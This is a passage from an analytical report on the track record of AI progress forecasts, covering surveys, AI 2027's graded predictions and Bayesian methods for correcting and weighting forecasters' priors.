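Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public. The typical participant, however, was less accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still less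 accurate than extending the trend.

Grace and colleagues had raised this possibility in their paper on the 2016 survey. They cited a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation, but hoped that AI researchers could use the regular trends in their field. A forecaster can add a simple extrapolation to the panel's forecasts as one more estimate, as long as it uses only data from before the period being updated on.

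### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Respondents to the AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 expected unusually fast AI progress. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual progress relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
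| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 |

The last column is a rough calculation using log odds for percentages, the logarithm of revenue, and the raw score for RE-Bench. It shows errors in both directions, leaning towards underestimates. The FrontierMath result makes the respondents look more accurate than they were, because the median combines answers given before and after o3.

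The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey supplied an old figure for OpenAI. Even with the right starting point of about $6.4 billion, respondents who expected revenue to double or triple would have said at most $19 billion. Respondents also gave too low a chance, 30%, that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with biological and similar weapons, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

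Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following year and a half. He ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

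| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd | 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
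| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, so he expected too little from small early gains. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

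The worst miss was on mathematics, where the surveyed researchers expected a wait of about 29 years and the actual wait was under two, an error by a factor of about 17. Experts on the panel came closer in 2025, when Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one that year at only 5%.

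### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made the opposite error by predicting progress that was mostly too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with what their scenario had predicted for the same period. By February 2026, the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. Its revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

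The single figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which forecast is used for comparison. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons were almost exactly on pace with a central run of the timelines model, but at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

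The overall figure was revised to about 75% in July 2026 and to a range of 70% to 90% in August. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, had been dropped, so some of the apparent catching up may come from the change in what was counted.

A pace below 100% is not clear evidence of bias either. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely value comes before its median, so events should arrive later than the scenario more often than not.

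*2025 in AI predictions* lists two bolder predictions and marks both as false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. But by Todd's dates, McLau's date was about nine months too early, while the researchers surveyed in the same period were about 28 years too late. Marking forecasts as true or false can therefore make a much better forecast look like the worse one, so a forecaster who wants to correct a prior should record how far off each date was.

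### A wrong centre or too narrow a range

A forecast can miss because its centre is wrong or because its range is too narrow. The centre needs to move if most errors are in the same direction, and the range needs to widen if errors in both directions exceed the stated uncertainty. The 2022 survey had both faults, with nine errors in one direction and eight of them beyond the 10% date. A single surprising result, such as an Olympiad gold medal forecast at 2.3%, could come from either fault.

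In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) found a way to detect overly narrow ranges before the outcomes were known. He had asked people for 90% ranges on questions about AI, such as how it would rank in a programming contest. The ranges for that question were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. People were similarly overconfident on the other questions. Averaging the respondents' probabilities would correct some of this overconfidence.

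To see how to correct a prior for both faults, suppose a group once forecast five milestones, each with a log standard deviation of 0.35.

| Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | ln(actual / forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.92 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 3 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.29 |

The estimates were generally too late. The average error is −0.42, so the milestones typically took 66% of the forecast time. The ranges were also too narrow, because the errors have a standard deviation of 0.53 around that average, larger than the stated 0.35.

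The same group now forecasts 12 years for a sixth milestone. The simplest correction multiplies this by 0.66, which gives 7.9 years, and widens the log standard deviation to 0.53. But five errors are a small sample, and part of the average may be luck. If the forecaster thought beforehand that the group's lasting bias was probably small, with a mean of zero and a log standard deviation of 0.3, the right correction is

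shift = average error × 0.3² / (0.3² + variance of the average error)

With five independent errors, that variance is 0.53²/5 = 0.057. The shift is then 61% of the average error, and the median becomes 9.3 years.

The errors may not be independent. Suppose surges and lulls in AI progress affect all five milestones together, adding a shared error with a log standard deviation of 0.53, the same as the individual errors. Averaging does not reduce a shared error, so the variance of the average error rises to 0.53² + 0.057 = 0.34, and the shift falls to 21% of the average error.

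| Correction | Median (years) | Log standard deviation | 90% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.35 | 6.7 to 21 |
| Full shift | 7.9 | 0.53 | 3.3 to 19 |
| Partial shift, independent errors | 9.3 | 0.56 | 3.7 to 24 |
| Partial shift, shared surge | 11 | 0.80 | 3.0 to 41 |

The range in the last row is much wider because progress toward the next milestone may have its own surge or lull. If a group's misses probably share a cause, the forecaster should mostly widen the prior and shift it only a little.

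Kokotajlo has applied this kind of correction to *AI 2027* by dividing the scenario's wait until an event by the observed pace of progress. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028 (both dates imply an original wait of about 20 months). The method shifts the forecast but doesn't widen it. Kokotajlo moved his model's date only one month earlier because of it.

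### Why these corrections are weak

Most of the recent scores, including those from the tournament, the 2022 survey and Todd's comparison, cover the same few years, when language models improved faster than people expected. Counting each missed benchmark as separate evidence therefore makes the bias look far better established than it is.

The direction of the error can also change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland moved his dates later, relying on an earlier adjustment that had put the superhuman coder in 2030 when his old model gave December 2028. By Lifland and colleagues' calculation, METR's report on Anthropic three months later implied that AI was already speeding up research as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had forecast for five months after that. If their much earlier new dates are right, his August change made the forecast less accurate.

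However, forecasters can learn from a surprise. In a 2021 contest run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but progress was much faster. When Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023, the results landed near the middle of his predicted ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Adjusting those forecasts for the 2021 error would have made them less accurate.

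Selection distorts the record too. A table like the one above leaves out milestones that AI hasn't reached, because they have no actual wait to compare with the forecast. Alexander's full scoring, which includes overdue milestones such as Angry Birds, found as many milestones late as early. But the eleven he marks as reached took, on average, about three-quarters of the time the experts had forecast, measured from 2016, so counting only those makes the experts look clearly biased towards late dates. People who write forecasting questions also tend to choose benchmarks that are about to become interesting, which probably over-represents the areas where AI is improving fastest.

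Even an unbiased record on short-range forecasts may be a poor guide to accuracy about distant dates. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. No number of correct benchmark forecasts would settle a disagreement about whether the benchmarks measure the right things. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks they measure the wrong things can expect fast progress on them and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

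In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander argued against correcting for supposed bias, because experts already try to allow for their own errors and each side in the debate tends to see bias only in the other. By 2026 he was calling AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters had underestimated its progress every year, though he noted that some experts deny there is a problem. His earlier objection is stronger against corrections based on an impression of who tends to believe hype than against those based on a record of errors with dates. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys show that such a record can support contradictory corrections.

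Correcting a pre-data prior can also bring back the data that the forecaster was trying to keep out. In this report's first invented example, the experts expected a doubling time of 10 months and the data gave 5. If the forecaster halves the experts' estimate because it was twice as long as the data implied, and then applies the same data, the posterior is 5.0 months instead of 5.4. The prior and the data now match, but only because the forecaster used the data to set the prior.

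To avoid this, the forecaster should use only errors known before the new data begin. Someone who will update on models released after February 2023 can use Rethink Priorities' scoring of the 2016 survey, which supports no shift. They should not shift the prior to correct for the tournament's misses on benchmarks, because the same models produced both the misses and the later data. Widening the prior in response to the misses also uses the data, but does less harm because it gives the prior less influence.

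### Whether to favour the groups with better records

The case for favouring AI experts over superforecasters is that the experts in the tournament gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes in the table, and Todd's comparison a few years later points the same way. A forecaster could weight the two groups using Marvel and Webb's method, which multiplies each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened.

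The result depends heavily on how many separate events the four outcomes represent. If they were independent, the product of the experts' probabilities is about 65 times that of the superforecasters', and a forecaster who began with equal weights on the two groups would end up giving the experts 98%. If one surge produced all four, they count as roughly one event, so the forecaster would use the ratio of the average probabilities, which is 2.5, and give the experts 72%. The 72% figure is much more reasonable, since all four results came from the same kind of model improving over the same three years.

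The experts may also have beaten the superforecasters through optimism rather than skill. If specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, their forecasts would look good when it advances quickly and bad when it doesn't. The tournament's climate experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

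Forecasting skill may not carry over between subjects either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) says that people who forecast very well in one domain don't necessarily do so in others, and that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also finds little evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage on technical subjects or over long periods. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, but only nine of the experts who answered that question specialised in AI.

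Metaculus's long-range AI forecasts have been unstable, even though it gives more weight to users with better records. Its forecast date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published results that mostly confirmed a known trend.

Company leaders have perhaps the best recent record, but their forecasts are the hardest to use as a prior. They have seen models and experiments that outsiders learn about months later. When those models appear in the capability data, a forecaster who started from the leaders' predictions will count the same evidence twice. Leaders also benefit when investors expect rapid progress, so we can't tell from a record built during a surge how they would forecast during a slowdown.

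For questions about benchmarks in the next year or two, giving AI experts about 70% of the weight is defensible, provided that the new data exclude the models whose results justified the extra weight. For the 2030s and beyond, the tournament gives almost no reason to depart from equal weights.
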